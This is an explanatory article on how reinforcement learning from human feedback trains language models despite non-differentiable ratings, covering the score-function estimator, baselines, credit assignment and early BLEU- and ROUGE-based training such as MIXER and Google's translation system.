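# Human judgments as non-differentiable rewards: how reinforcement learning from human feedback works and where it came from

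## Where a human rating breaks the chain of gradients

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training AI models on people's judgments of what the models produce. A model writes a text, a person or a program that imitates people's scores rates it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring texts more probable. Early experiments used the technique on video games and other control problems. It became famous at the end of 2022, when OpenAI credited it in the announcement of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its origin to problems that are hard to specify because people often have preferences they cannot put into words, let alone a formula.

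To train a neural network, the kind of program behind these models, a computer ordinarily traces the network's error back, one arithmetic step at a time, to each number inside the network that contributed to it. A person's opinion of a text has no formula, so nobody can trace it back in this way. RLHF works around this problem.

### Gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training changes the parameters little by little to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient gives the direction of these changes. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. These rates are called partial derivatives (Mohamed,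 Rosca and colleagues, 2019, *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*).

Take a network with only two parameters, w = 2 and v = 3, and feed it the input x = 1. It computes h = w · x = 2 and then the output y = v · h = 6. The right answer is 5, and the loss is the squared error, (6 − 5)² = 1. Backpropagation is the procedure that finds the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards with the chain rule:

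- The loss changes with y at the rate 2 · (6 − 5) = 2.
- y changes with v at the rate h = 2, so the loss changes with v at the rate 2 · 2 = 4.
- y changes with h at the rate v = 3, and h changes with w at the rate x = 1, so the loss changes with w at the rate 2 · 3 · 1 = 6.

The gradient is therefore 6 for w and 4 for v. Both entries are positive, so both parameters should decrease. Subtracting a hundredth of each entry gives w = 1.94 and v = 2.96. The output falls to about 5.74 and the loss from 1 to about 0.55. Real training repeats this step many times with billions of parameters, using the same kind of arithmetic.

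Every link in that chain had a derivative the computer could calculate. If one derivative is missing, nothing upstream of that link gets a usable gradient. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) states that backpropagation is sufficient only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters.

### How a language model picks its words

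A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text it has produced so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt is a newspaper article about a town council with a request for a two-sentence summary, and the model has written "The council voted to" so far. For simplicity, assume only three tokens can come next, "close", "sell" and "keep", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a special token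 that ends the answer. The probability of the whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, and a reward is a number that measures how good the result was. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat's policy switches the heater on or off according to the temperature, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run from start to finish.

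The terms of reinforcement learning are easy to apply to a language model. In *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Wolfe describes the model as the policy, the text so far as the situation, and the next token as the action, with the reward arriving when someone rates the finished text. One prompt and its answer make up an episode. Many RLHF programs treat the entire answer as a single action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) also describes a version in which each token is an action and every reward except the last is zero, which gives the same total reward.

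### A target text and a verdict

Most training of language models is supervised, meaning that someone supplies the right answer. Suppose a journalist reads the article and writes, "The council voted to close the pool. Repairs would have cost too much." At the fifth word, the target is "close". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target token, here −log 0.665, or about 0.41. Its derivatives with respect to the three scores are −0.335 for "close", 0.245 for "sell" and 0.090 for "keep". A step that lowers the loss therefore raises the score for "close" and lowers the other two, each by a definite amount. Every other token in the journalist's text yields a similar correction.

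Computing this loss from the parameters involves no randomness, because the model doesn't have to sample a word. The computer reads the target from a file, looks up the probability the model assigned to it, and backpropagates.

If a reader with two buttons, thumbs up and thumbs down, replaces the journalist, the model has to write the summary itself by sampling. This time it happens to sample "sell": "The council voted to sell the pool. Repairs would have cost too much." The reader knows the article and presses thumbs down. That is one bit of information about thirteen words, and it neither identifies "sell" as the mistake nor supplies the correct word, "close". A thumbs up would also have left open whether a better summary existed. Lambert draws the same contrast between supervised fine-tuning, which corrects the model token by token towards one specific response, and RLHF, which trains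 it on which whole responses are better and which to avoid.

A thin signal would still be usable if a computer could backpropagate from it. It can't, and there is more than one reason why.

### Three obstacles under one name

Researchers call a reward like the reader's thumb rating "non-differentiable". The term covers three different problems: the score may stay flat or jump, the scorer may be something that nobody can differentiate, and the output may be a random draw from a list of words. All three occur when the reader rates the summary.

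Suppose a reader's satisfaction with a summary is a number between 0 and 10, and they press thumbs up at 6 or above. Improving the summary so that their satisfaction rises from 3 to 4, or from 7.2 to 7.3, doesn't change the rating. The rating changes only at 6, where it jumps from 0 to 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere else and doesn't exist at 6, so backpropagation would return only zeros. Asking which of two summaries is better causes the same problem, because the answer is still one or the other. A seven-point scale has more and smaller jumps, but the rating is still flat between them. Machine-made scores can have this problem too. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a study of forgery detection in images and text, distinguishes scores that are discrete from the start, such as right or wrong on a multiple-choice question, from continuous measures that a designer has cut at a threshold. The thumbs-up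 rating here is of the second kind, since it cuts satisfaction at 6.

Even if the reader rated summaries with a continuous slider instead of buttons, and the rating varied smoothly with the quality of the summary, backpropagation would still stop at the reader. It needs the derivative of every step between the words and the score, and those steps take place in the reader's head. This is why Wolfe calls the human score "a bit of a black box". Mohamed and colleagues list the two problems separately, distinguishing a non-differentiable function from a function whose output is all that anyone can observe. Software can be just as opaque. In *Learning to Present* (2026), where the task is to produce presentation slides, part of the reward comes from another language model, which the training program can only send requests to and receive grades from.

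One can estimate the derivatives of a black box by brute force, changing one parameter slightly, asking for a new rating, recording the difference, and repeating this for every parameter. A model with 405 billion parameters would need 405 billion ratings per training step, which would take a reader nearly 13,000 years at one rating per second. A worse problem, which doesn't depend on the reader, is that most of these changes would leave the wording of the summary exactly the same.

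Replacing the human reader with a neural network isolates that trouble, provided the network scores summaries smoothly and a computer can work out its derivatives in full. The experiments of 2017 introduced a network of roughly this kind as a stand-in for the human. Backpropagation can then pass through the scorer to the words of the summary, but it stops there. The program picked the fifth word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 gives "close", one from there to 0.910 gives "sell", and anything higher gives "keep". If the draw is 0.50 and a small change in the parameters raises the probability of "close" to 0.666, the same draw still gives "close", so the summary and its score don't change. There is no intermediate word between "close" and "sell" that such a small change could produce. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroMAS* that the reward cannot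 be differentiated through the sampled tokens because text is discrete. Their system consists of several language models that send each other written messages, so the obstacle arises at every message as well as at the final answer.

The scorer in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) is differentiable, but applying its gradient directly to tokens is still infeasible. The gradient is taken with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside a language model, so the method adjusts the embeddings and converts them back into words at the end. Continuous outputs, like the pixels of an image, are much easier to adjust, since a pixel can become slightly brighter. According to *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), researchers have studied backpropagation through the reward extensively for diffusion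 models with continuous outputs, which build up an output by removing noise in steps, but much less for the discrete kind that produces text.

A slider removes the jumps, and replacing the reader with a smooth network also removes the black box, but neither removes the sampling. Wolfe explains that RLHF needs reinforcement learning because nobody can differentiate a human. This is correct but incomplete, because for text the need remains even when a network does the scoring.

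### The average reward is smooth

Training gets past all three obstacles by optimizing the average reward over all the summaries that the model might write. This average has a useful gradient, even though the reward of one particular summary does not.

If everything in the earlier summary except the fifth word is fixed, and the reader gives a thumbs up (1) for "close" and a thumbs down (0) for the other two options, each summary earns 1 or 0. The expected reward, meaning the average over many draws, is 0.665 · 1 + 0.245 · 0 + 0.090 · 0 = 0.665. If the model's score for "close" rises from 2 to 2.1, the word's probability rises to 0.687, and so does the expected reward. The expected reward rises with the score without flat stretches or jumps, even though the reader's ratings stay the same.

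In general, for a prompt x, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x; θ) · R(x, y)

where θ stands for the parameters, the sum runs over every possible text y, π is the probability that the model produces y, and R is the reward that y would get. The parameters appear only in π. Each R is a fixed number attached to a text, and it makes no difference whether it came from a formula, a button or a mood. (If the same reader would judge the same text differently on different days, R is the average of those judgments.) Softmax makes the probabilities vary smoothly with the scores, the scores vary smoothly with the parameters, and a sum of smooth functions with fixed weights is smooth. Schulman and colleagues give the general condition: the probability of an outcome must be a continuous function of the parameters, but the reward may jump as it likes from one outcome to the next. They add that the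 function need not have a derivative at every single point, which is just as well, because many networks contain functions with kinks.

Sampling blocks the gradient for any one summary, but it also makes the average reward smooth. A model that always took the top-scoring token would write "close" every time and get a reward of 1 as the score for "sell" rose from 1 to 2. Just past 2, the reward would drop to 0, so it would again change in steps. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson says random policies are used because deterministic ones are not differentiable in their parameters. The course notes *Policy Gradient Methods* describe the same abruptness in rules that mostly take the action with the highest estimated value, where an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can change which action that is.

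The expected reward can be smooth and still have a slope at or near zero. If the reader dislikes every summary equally, the expected reward is the same for all parameters, so its gradient is zero. If "close" has a probability of one in a million, the slope with respect to its score is also about one in a million.

Computing the sum exactly would also require the reader to rate every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around 10²³⁵ possible texts of fifty tokens. Han and Hu call the space of responses too large to enumerate. In practice, the gradient has to be estimated from a handful of sampled summaries and their ratings.

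## Estimating a gradient from sampled outputs and their scores

The gradient of the expected reward, like the expected reward itself, is an average over the model's texts, so a handful of rated summaries can be enough to estimate it. After the reader rates a summary, the computer calculates which parameter changes would make that summary more probable and multiplies those changes by the rating.

### Deriving the estimator

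The derivation takes four steps and starts from the expected reward, J = Σ π(y) · R(y), where the sum runs over all possible texts y. The formulas omit the prompt and the parameters θ for brevity, and ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ.

1. ∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and R(y) passes through as a constant. This assumes that each probability varies smoothly with the parameters and that the rating of a given text doesn't depend on them.
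2. ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y). This is the chain rule for the logarithm. It requires π(y) to be above zero, which softmax guarantees.
3. ∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]. E stands for the average over texts that the model writes. This step only applies the definition of an average, so it assumes nothing new.
4. ∇J ≈ the mean of R(y) · ∇log π(y) over N sampled texts. This assumes that the model wrote the samples with its current parameters.

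The terms in step 1 have no probability in front of them, so there is nothing to sample from. Step 2 makes sampling possible by rewriting every term as a probability times something the computer can calculate.

Step 1 is valid when text length is limited, because there are then finitely many possible texts. It can fail for continuous outputs. Mohamed and colleagues give an example in which a program draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ, and the reward is the number itself. The average reward is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator averages to −1/2, which has the wrong sign. The derivation fails because θ sets the upper end of the interval, so raising θ makes some numbers possible that previously had zero probability. A softmax avoids this problem because it gives every token a nonzero probability whatever the parameters are.

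In the finished formula, R is only a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiated. The factor ∇log π(y) depends only on the model, and backpropagation computes it in the usual way. This method also takes far less work than nudging the parameters one at a time, because one rated summary gives a noisy gradient estimate for all of them.

Statisticians call ∇log π(y) the score function, so the method is called the "score-function estimator". (This "score" is unrelated to the reader's rating.) According to Mohamed and colleagues, several groups derived the formula independently in the 1960s, one of them while designing stable nuclear reactors. Researchers studying queues derived it again in the 1980s and called it the likelihood-ratio method. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Williams developed it for neural networks under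 the name REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward. Williams also showed how to combine it with backpropagation when only a network's output is random and everything before that is deterministic, as in language models.

### A loss for ordinary software

Deep learning software is designed to compute the gradient of a loss, so it helps to have a loss whose gradient is the estimate. For one sampled text, this loss is

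L = −R(y) · log π(y)

with the text and its rating held constant. Schulman and colleagues call this a surrogate loss, and they derive a general version for networks that mix random and ordinary steps in any order.

This loss is almost the same as the supervised training loss, −log π(target). To adapt a supervised training program, a programmer replaces the journalist's summary with the model's own and multiplies the loss by the rating. With a rating of 1, training treats the model's summary as if a journalist had written it. A rating of 0 produces no update, and a rating of −1 reverses the update, making the summary less likely.

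The value of the surrogate loss doesn't measure progress, however. When the model samples "close" with probability 0.665 and gets a thumbs up, the loss is about 0.41. When it samples "sell" and gets a thumbs down, the loss is 0, which is lower although the summary is worse. Only the gradient is useful, and it is correct only for the parameters that produced the sample, so the model has to write new texts as training goes on. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the texts and the software that trains on them can make a language model's training run collapse, whereas older game-playing agents learned well from data generated by earlier versions of themselves.

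### A worked example

Suppose the model assigns equal scores, called logits, to the three candidates for the fifth word of the council summary: "close", "sell" and "keep". Each word then has a probability of 1/3. The reader's scores are 1 for "close" and 0 for the other two.

The expected reward is then the probability of "close". Its exact gradient with respect to the three logits is (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), from the standard softmax derivatives 1/3 · (1 − 1/3) and −1/3 · 1/3. The estimate uses the direction ∇log π. Its entry for the sampled word is 1 minus that word's probability, and its entry for each other word is the negative of that word's probability.

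| Sampled word | Rating | Direction ∇log π | Rating × direction | (Rating − 1/3) × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 1 | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | (4/9, −2/9, −2/9) |
| sell | 0 | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | (0, 0, 0) | (1/9, −2/9, 1/9) |
| keep | 0 | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | (0, 0, 0) | (1/9, 1/9, −2/9) |
| Average | 1/3 | (0, 0, 0) | (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) | (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) |

Two out of three samples give an estimate of zero, and the third gives three times the true gradient, so the average in the fourth column is exactly the true gradient.

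The last column subtracts a baseline, here the average rating of 1/3, before multiplying. Subtracting it does not change the average of the products, because the three directions average to zero and so does any constant multiple of them. The same holds for every policy, since probabilities add up to 1 and the gradient of 1 is zero, as long as the baseline does not depend on which word the model sampled.

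The baseline reduces the noise, which is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the first component, the variance is 8/81 without the baseline and 2/81 with it. Averaging over N samples divides the variance by N, so without the baseline the reader would have to rate four times as many summaries for the same precision.

### Ratings have no natural zero

If the reader adds 10 to every rating, "close" earns 11 and the other two words earn 10. The reader's preferences don't change, and neither does the average estimate, whose first component is still (22/3 − 10/3 − 10/3) / 3 = 2/9. But the variance rises from 8/81 to about 25.3, so the reader would need 1,024 times as many ratings as with a baseline to get an equally precise estimate.

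This matters because human ratings, unlike amounts of money, have no meaningful zero. The same neutral opinion is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a 0 on a scale from −3 to 3. On the first scale, a program without a baseline reinforces every summary it samples, including the terrible ones, and favors good summaries only by reinforcing them more strongly. Subtracting the average rating as a baseline makes the two scales equivalent.

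Williams recommended a running average of past rewards as the baseline, and later methods use a second network's prediction or the average reward over several answers to the same prompt. The choice of baseline can affect what is learned as well as how fast. Williams simulated a unit that draws numbers from a bell curve and adjusts the curve's centre and width. When rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero, ending exploration before the centre had reached even a local maximum of the reward.

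The average reward isn't always a good baseline, though. In the later stage of training, when "close" has a probability of 0.665, "sell" 0.245 and "keep" 0.090, the variance summed over the three components is 0.040 with no baseline and 0.097 with the average reward of 0.665 as the baseline. Subtracting the average more than doubles the variance because unlikely words have longer directions, with a squared length of 1.33 for "keep" and only 0.18 for "close". Samples of "sell" and "keep" score zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient estimate until the baseline is subtracted, which makes their contributions large.

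*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy, which dates from the 1990s and uses a weighted average of the rewards as the baseline, with each reward weighted in proportion to the squared length of its direction. In this example, it gives a baseline of 0.245 and a variance of 0.011. When the three words were equally likely, the three lengths were also equal, so the plain average was the best baseline.

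### When the reward has a derivative

The score-function estimator does not use information about how the reward would change if the output were slightly different. This loses nothing when the reward is a human rating, because a rating doesn't include that information. When the reward is a smooth, computable function of a continuous output, the information is available, and the pathwise gradient uses it.

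Imagine a model that sets the brightness of one pixel. It computes a mean μ and adds random noise ε with a variance of 1, so the brightness is y = μ + ε. The reward is −(y − t)², where t is the ideal brightness. Once the program has drawn ε, the rest is ordinary arithmetic, and raising μ by a little raises y by the same amount. The computer can therefore differentiate the reward straight through the sample and get −2(y − t). Averaged over ε, this is the true gradient. In general, if the output is a function g(ε, θ) of the parameters and some independent noise, then

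∇E[R(g(ε, θ))] = E[∇R(g(ε, θ))]

If μ is one unit too high, both methods give a gradient of −2 on average. The variance is 4 for the pathwise gradient and 30 for the score-function estimator, or 18 with the average reward as a baseline.

The pathwise gradient requires the derivative of the reward and an output that varies smoothly with the parameters when the noise is fixed. Schulman and colleagues add that the reward must not jump as the parameters change. A thumbs-up rating of the pixel jumps between two values and is flat everywhere else, so its slope is zero for almost every draw. The pathwise estimate would then be zero too, with no error message, even though a better mean would earn more thumbs up. The score-function estimator requires only smooth probabilities, samples and the value of each reward, so it also works for discrete outputs and rewards that jump.

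Williams described both routes in 1992, including backpropagation through a generator of normally distributed random numbers. He noted that this second route generally fails for a unit that outputs 0 or 1. It also fails for text, because tokens are discrete too, unless one replaces them with continuous blends of tokens.

Where both methods are valid, the pathwise gradient is usually less noisy, but Mohamed and colleagues compared the two on several families of functions and found no ranking that held in every case. The pathwise gradient gets noisier as the reward becomes more sharply peaked, because the reward's derivative is then very large in some places and close to zero in others.

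### One rating for thirteen words

The noise also depends on how many random choices go into each output. Suppose for simplicity that each of the council summary's thirteen words has its own logits and is drawn independently from three equally likely options, and that only the fifth word affects the rating. The other twelve words contribute nothing to the true gradient, but in any single sample the computer multiplies their directions by the rating too, which adds noise. Even with the baseline of 1/3, the total variance is 25 times the squared length of the gradient. The reader would have to rate 25 summaries to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient, or 2,001 if there were a thousand irrelevant words.

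Schulman and colleagues note that this growth in variance is often linear in the number of sampled variables, as it is here. Mohamed and colleagues find that it is quadratic when the reward is a sum with one term for each variable. A pathwise gradient wouldn't have this problem in the council example, because the derivative of the rating with respect to an irrelevant word would be zero from the start.

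*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) estimates this noise by multiplying the average squared length of the direction by the variance of the reward. This rule of thumb assumes that the reward and the direction are uncorrelated, which can't be exactly true. Mohamed and colleagues show that the gradient is the covariance of the two, so it would be zero if they were uncorrelated. The rule still works well when the noise is much larger than the signal. For the fifth word alone, it gives double the true variance, but for all thirteen words it is only 4% too high.

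Deciding which words deserve the praise or the blame is known as credit assignment. The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the estimate for a whole text is

(R − b) · Σ ∇log π(yₜ | earlier tokens)

where b is the baseline and t counts the tokens. The factor in front is the same for every token, which *ARCA* (2026) describes as broadcasting one number over the whole text. If the summary that has the council selling the pool gets a thumbs down, "pool" and "Repairs" become less probable along with "sell". Williams described this as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times" and found the method especially slow for that reason.

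It works anyway because the errors cancel over many ratings. "Repairs" appears in both good and bad summaries, so the pushes up and down balance out, while "sell" appears only in bad ones and keeps getting pushed down. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Even if every token has its own true reward that nobody can observe, a single rating of the whole text gives the right gradient on average, as long as the rating equals the sum of the hidden rewards. The title claims more than the theorem proves, because the difficulty is noise, and the theorem puts no limit on how many ratings it takes for the noise to cancel.

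Rating each step separately would reduce the noise in the gradient estimate, but it requires predicting from a half-finished text how good the finished one will be. *RAPID* (2025), which trains small models on mathematics and coding, uses a single reward at the end, citing the difficulty of this prediction.

A cleverer baseline can do some of the same work. He and colleagues show that the baseline for each token may depend on everything written before it. Suppose it equals the rating one would expect at that point. Before the fifth word, the expected rating is 1/3. Once the model has written "sell", it is 0. The thumbs down is therefore a disappointment of 1/3 for "sell" and no surprise at all for "pool" or "Repairs", which now get no blame. (The four words before "sell" still get some, which has to average out as before.)

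The program needs these expected ratings, but Li and colleagues report that networks that predict them are notoriously hard to train for language models. Instead of using such a network, their baseline compares several answers to the same prompt and, at each position, gives more weight to answers whose earlier words were improbable. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with conventional baselines, it improved for hundreds of steps until the gradient suddenly surged and the scores fell. With their baseline, training stayed stable, and 4 answers per problem worked as well as 32.

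### Words the model never tries

Each term of the estimate corresponds to a text the model generated. A summary it never generates gets no rating, so there is no evidence that it would have been better.

A thumbs down raises the probability of other words but leaves their probabilities relative to each other unchanged. In the table, sampling "sell" with the baseline adds 1/9 to the logits of both "close" and "keep". Ruling out one option this way is real progress when there are three, but it is nearly useless with a vocabulary of 50,000. Because many texts share parameters, what the model learns from one text can also apply to similar ones, but it learns only from texts it has tried.

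Suppose the only good word has a probability of one in a million. The model would produce it about once in a million summaries. Every other summary earns 0, so without a baseline its gradient estimate is also 0. When the word does appear, its logit gets a push of almost 1, although the true slope is about one in a million. The estimate is still correct on average, but it is too noisy to be practical for training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly writes in the essay *bits per sample* that a model with a low success rate either learns almost nothing from a batch of answers or gets a giant spike in its gradient.

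*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) describes a word-categorization task in which one version of the reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Exact matches were so rare that the average reward stayed at zero for 100,000 episodes. A graded reward based on similarity of meaning rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5 during training. The two scales aren't comparable, but only the run with the graded reward showed any learning.

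Success can narrow the search as well. Williams discusses a simple learner with two actions that is certain to settle on one of them eventually. On average, it always moves towards the better action, but it always has some chance of settling on the worse one. If the worse action happens to earn rewards early, the learner chooses it more often, which gives it more chances to earn rewards, until the learner stops choosing the better action. Patel suspects that something similar happens in language models, where simple tricks that often work crowd out general strategies that the model rarely samples.

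### How much one rating can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a rating can convey. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the chance of a thumbs up is p, one rating carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is at most 1, when p is one half. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates 0.81 bits per answer when 2 out of 8 answers succeed and 0.54 when 1 out of 8 does.

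A journalist who supplies the right word gives the model only slightly more information than a thumbs rating when the three words are equally likely: 1.58 bits for "close", compared with 0.92 for the rating. The gap grows as the right word becomes less likely under the model. At a probability of one in a million, the journalist's word carries 20 bits and the thumbs rating about 0.00002.

The gap widens with length, because supervised training learns from every token while a rating covers the whole text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that ordinary training on text provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. A model that reasons for more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that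 take a million tokens, the figure is below one millionth of a bit.

Some experimental evidence fits these small numbers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested a method that freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest add-on had 3 million parameters, and in reinforcement learning it did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind once the dataset was too big for them. We would expect these results if reinforcement learning had little information to store, but they don't prove that this is the reason.

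A few bits can still make a big difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing the best of eight training runs adds at most three bits of information, but notes that this does not limit the improvement, because a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. Ord similarly concedes that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of what a model learns from internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little. Ord guesses that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of breadth, with models improving mainly at the tasks they trained on.

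Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative essay, attributes this to the few bits of information in the training signal all being about the task. As evidence, it notes that supervised training on a model's own successful answers does worse, even though that method has a loss on every token.

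That comparison is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information is which answers succeeded. With ratings of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the surrogate loss is the supervised loss on the successful answers, so the two methods have the same gradient on answers freshly sampled from the current model. If reinforcement learning does better, the advantage most likely comes from the failed answers, which become less probable when a baseline gives them negative weight, or from sampling new answers after every step.

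The essay's claim about where reinforcement learning can start is better supported. A program that had to learn English from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings alone would begin by producing random strings of tokens, all rated 0, so it would never improve. A model that has already learned from a vast amount of text writes decent summaries often enough for the ratings to differ, and a few thousand bits of information from those ratings can then make decent summaries more frequent.

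## Automatic text scores as rewards, before human feedback

Language researchers trained models on automatic scores before they trained them on people's ratings. They already judged translation and summarization programs by these scores, which count the words an output shares with a human-written text. Because the scores are non-differentiable, researchers from 2015 on used the score-function estimator to train models with these scores as rewards.

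### Counting shared words

The best-known of these scores is BLEU. According to Filipek's *TensorBLEU* (2025), Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 as a substitute for human evaluation of translations, which was slow and expensive.

Suppose the reference is the journalist's sentence "The council voted to close the pool", and the model wrote "The council voted to sell the pool". BLEU measures how much of the model's sentence also occurs in the reference. Ignoring capital letters:

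- 6 of its 7 single words match.
- 4 of its 6 two-word sequences match.
- 2 of its 5 three-word sequences match.
- 1 of its 4 four-word sequences matches.

The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, (6/7 · 4/6 · 2/5 · 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.49, which researchers usually multiply by 100 and report as 49. Two more rules keep repetitive or very short outputs from scoring too well. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so "the the the the the the the" gets 2 matches out of 7. If the output's length, c words, is less than the reference's length, r words, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). "The council voted to" matches perfectly, but this factor cuts its score to 0.47.

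ROUGE-2, a common score for summaries, is instead the fraction of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output, here 4 of 6, or 0.67.

Both scores can easily rank a false summary above a correct one. "Councillors decided to shut the pool" is correct, but it shares only one two-word sequence with the reference and nothing longer. Its ROUGE-2 is 0.17 and its BLEU is 0, unless the program adds a small correction to avoid zeros. The sentence about the council selling the pool scores higher on both.

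BLEU and ROUGE have published formulas, unlike a reader's opinion, but they still provide no usable gradient for backpropagation because they count whole-word matches in a sampled text.

### MIXER

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook (2015) introduced a training method called MIXER in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* to fix two faults of next-word training. The first, which they called exposure bias, is that the model learns to predict each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own. After one mistake it is in a situation it never saw in training, and errors accumulate. The second is that the loss is computed one word at a time, while researchers evaluate the finished text.

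REINFORCE addresses both problems, because the model writes the whole text itself and the program computes BLEU or ROUGE-2 at the end. However, training is hard to start from a random model. Without a correction for zeros, a BLEU score above zero requires at least one matching four-word sequence. A model that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 produces a particular four-word sequence once in 10¹⁶ attempts on average. Almost every reward would therefore be zero, and in the experiments plain REINFORCE from a random start did not converge within a reasonable time.

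MIXER therefore starts with a model already trained to predict the next word. On one of Ranzato and colleagues' datasets, such a model had a perplexity of 50, meaning it was choosing between roughly 50 words, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained model.

The switch to REINFORCE was gradual. For summarization, the model went through the data 20 times with ordinary next-word training. For the next 5 passes, it trained with REINFORCE on the last two words of each text and with the supervised loss on the rest. REINFORCE then covered the last four words, and so on until it covered the whole text. Training also failed to progress when the two losses were mixed without this schedule.

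The team tested MIXER on three tasks: writing a headline from the first sentence of a news article, translating subtitles of TED talks between German and English, and captioning photographs. Each model generated text by always picking its most probable next word.

| Task and score | Next-word training | DAD | E2E | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
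| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Captioning, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

MIXER has the best result in every row, but reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of its improvement. DAD, short for Data as Demonstrator, is a supervised method that sometimes feeds the model its own words during training but keeps the original targets, so a target may not fit the words before it. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. DAD still improved translation by 2.38 points, compared with MIXER's 2.99. In summarization, DAD did slightly worse than next-word training, and only MIXER did better.

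### A rival that used backpropagation

The column labelled E2E is for End-to-End BackProp, a method that tries to avoid sampling. At each step, the program keeps the k most probable words and feeds the model a blend of them, weighted by their probabilities. With k = 2, the blend for the fifth word of the council summary would be 73% "close" and 27% "sell", based on the earlier probabilities. These weights change smoothly with the parameters, so backpropagation can pass through them.

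E2E was no better than next-word training in translation and worse in the other two tasks. Ranzato and colleagues conclude that optimizing the final score directly works better than making a series of discrete choices differentiable. Their experiment can't establish this, because MIXER and E2E differed both in how they obtained a gradient and in what they optimized. E2E still used the word-by-word loss, which may be why it did worse than MIXER. A cleaner test would train the blended model on a smooth approximation of BLEU, or give REINFORCE a word-by-word reward.

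### Higher scores, same ratings

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried the approach on a much larger scale in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They trained their networks on next-word prediction until the networks stopped improving, then continued with a mixture of that objective and reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, the reward was a variant called GLEU. It counts the matching sequences of one to four words in the output and the reference, divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each, and takes the smaller fraction. For the sentence about selling the pool, both fractions are 13/22, or 0.59.

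Reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of eight English-to-French models from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60. The team then combined eight English-to-French models into one system and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 examples on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| English to French | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
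| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU went up by 0.81, but the ratings didn't improve. The paper offers three possible reasons: 500 examples may be too few, the gain in BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people mean by quality.

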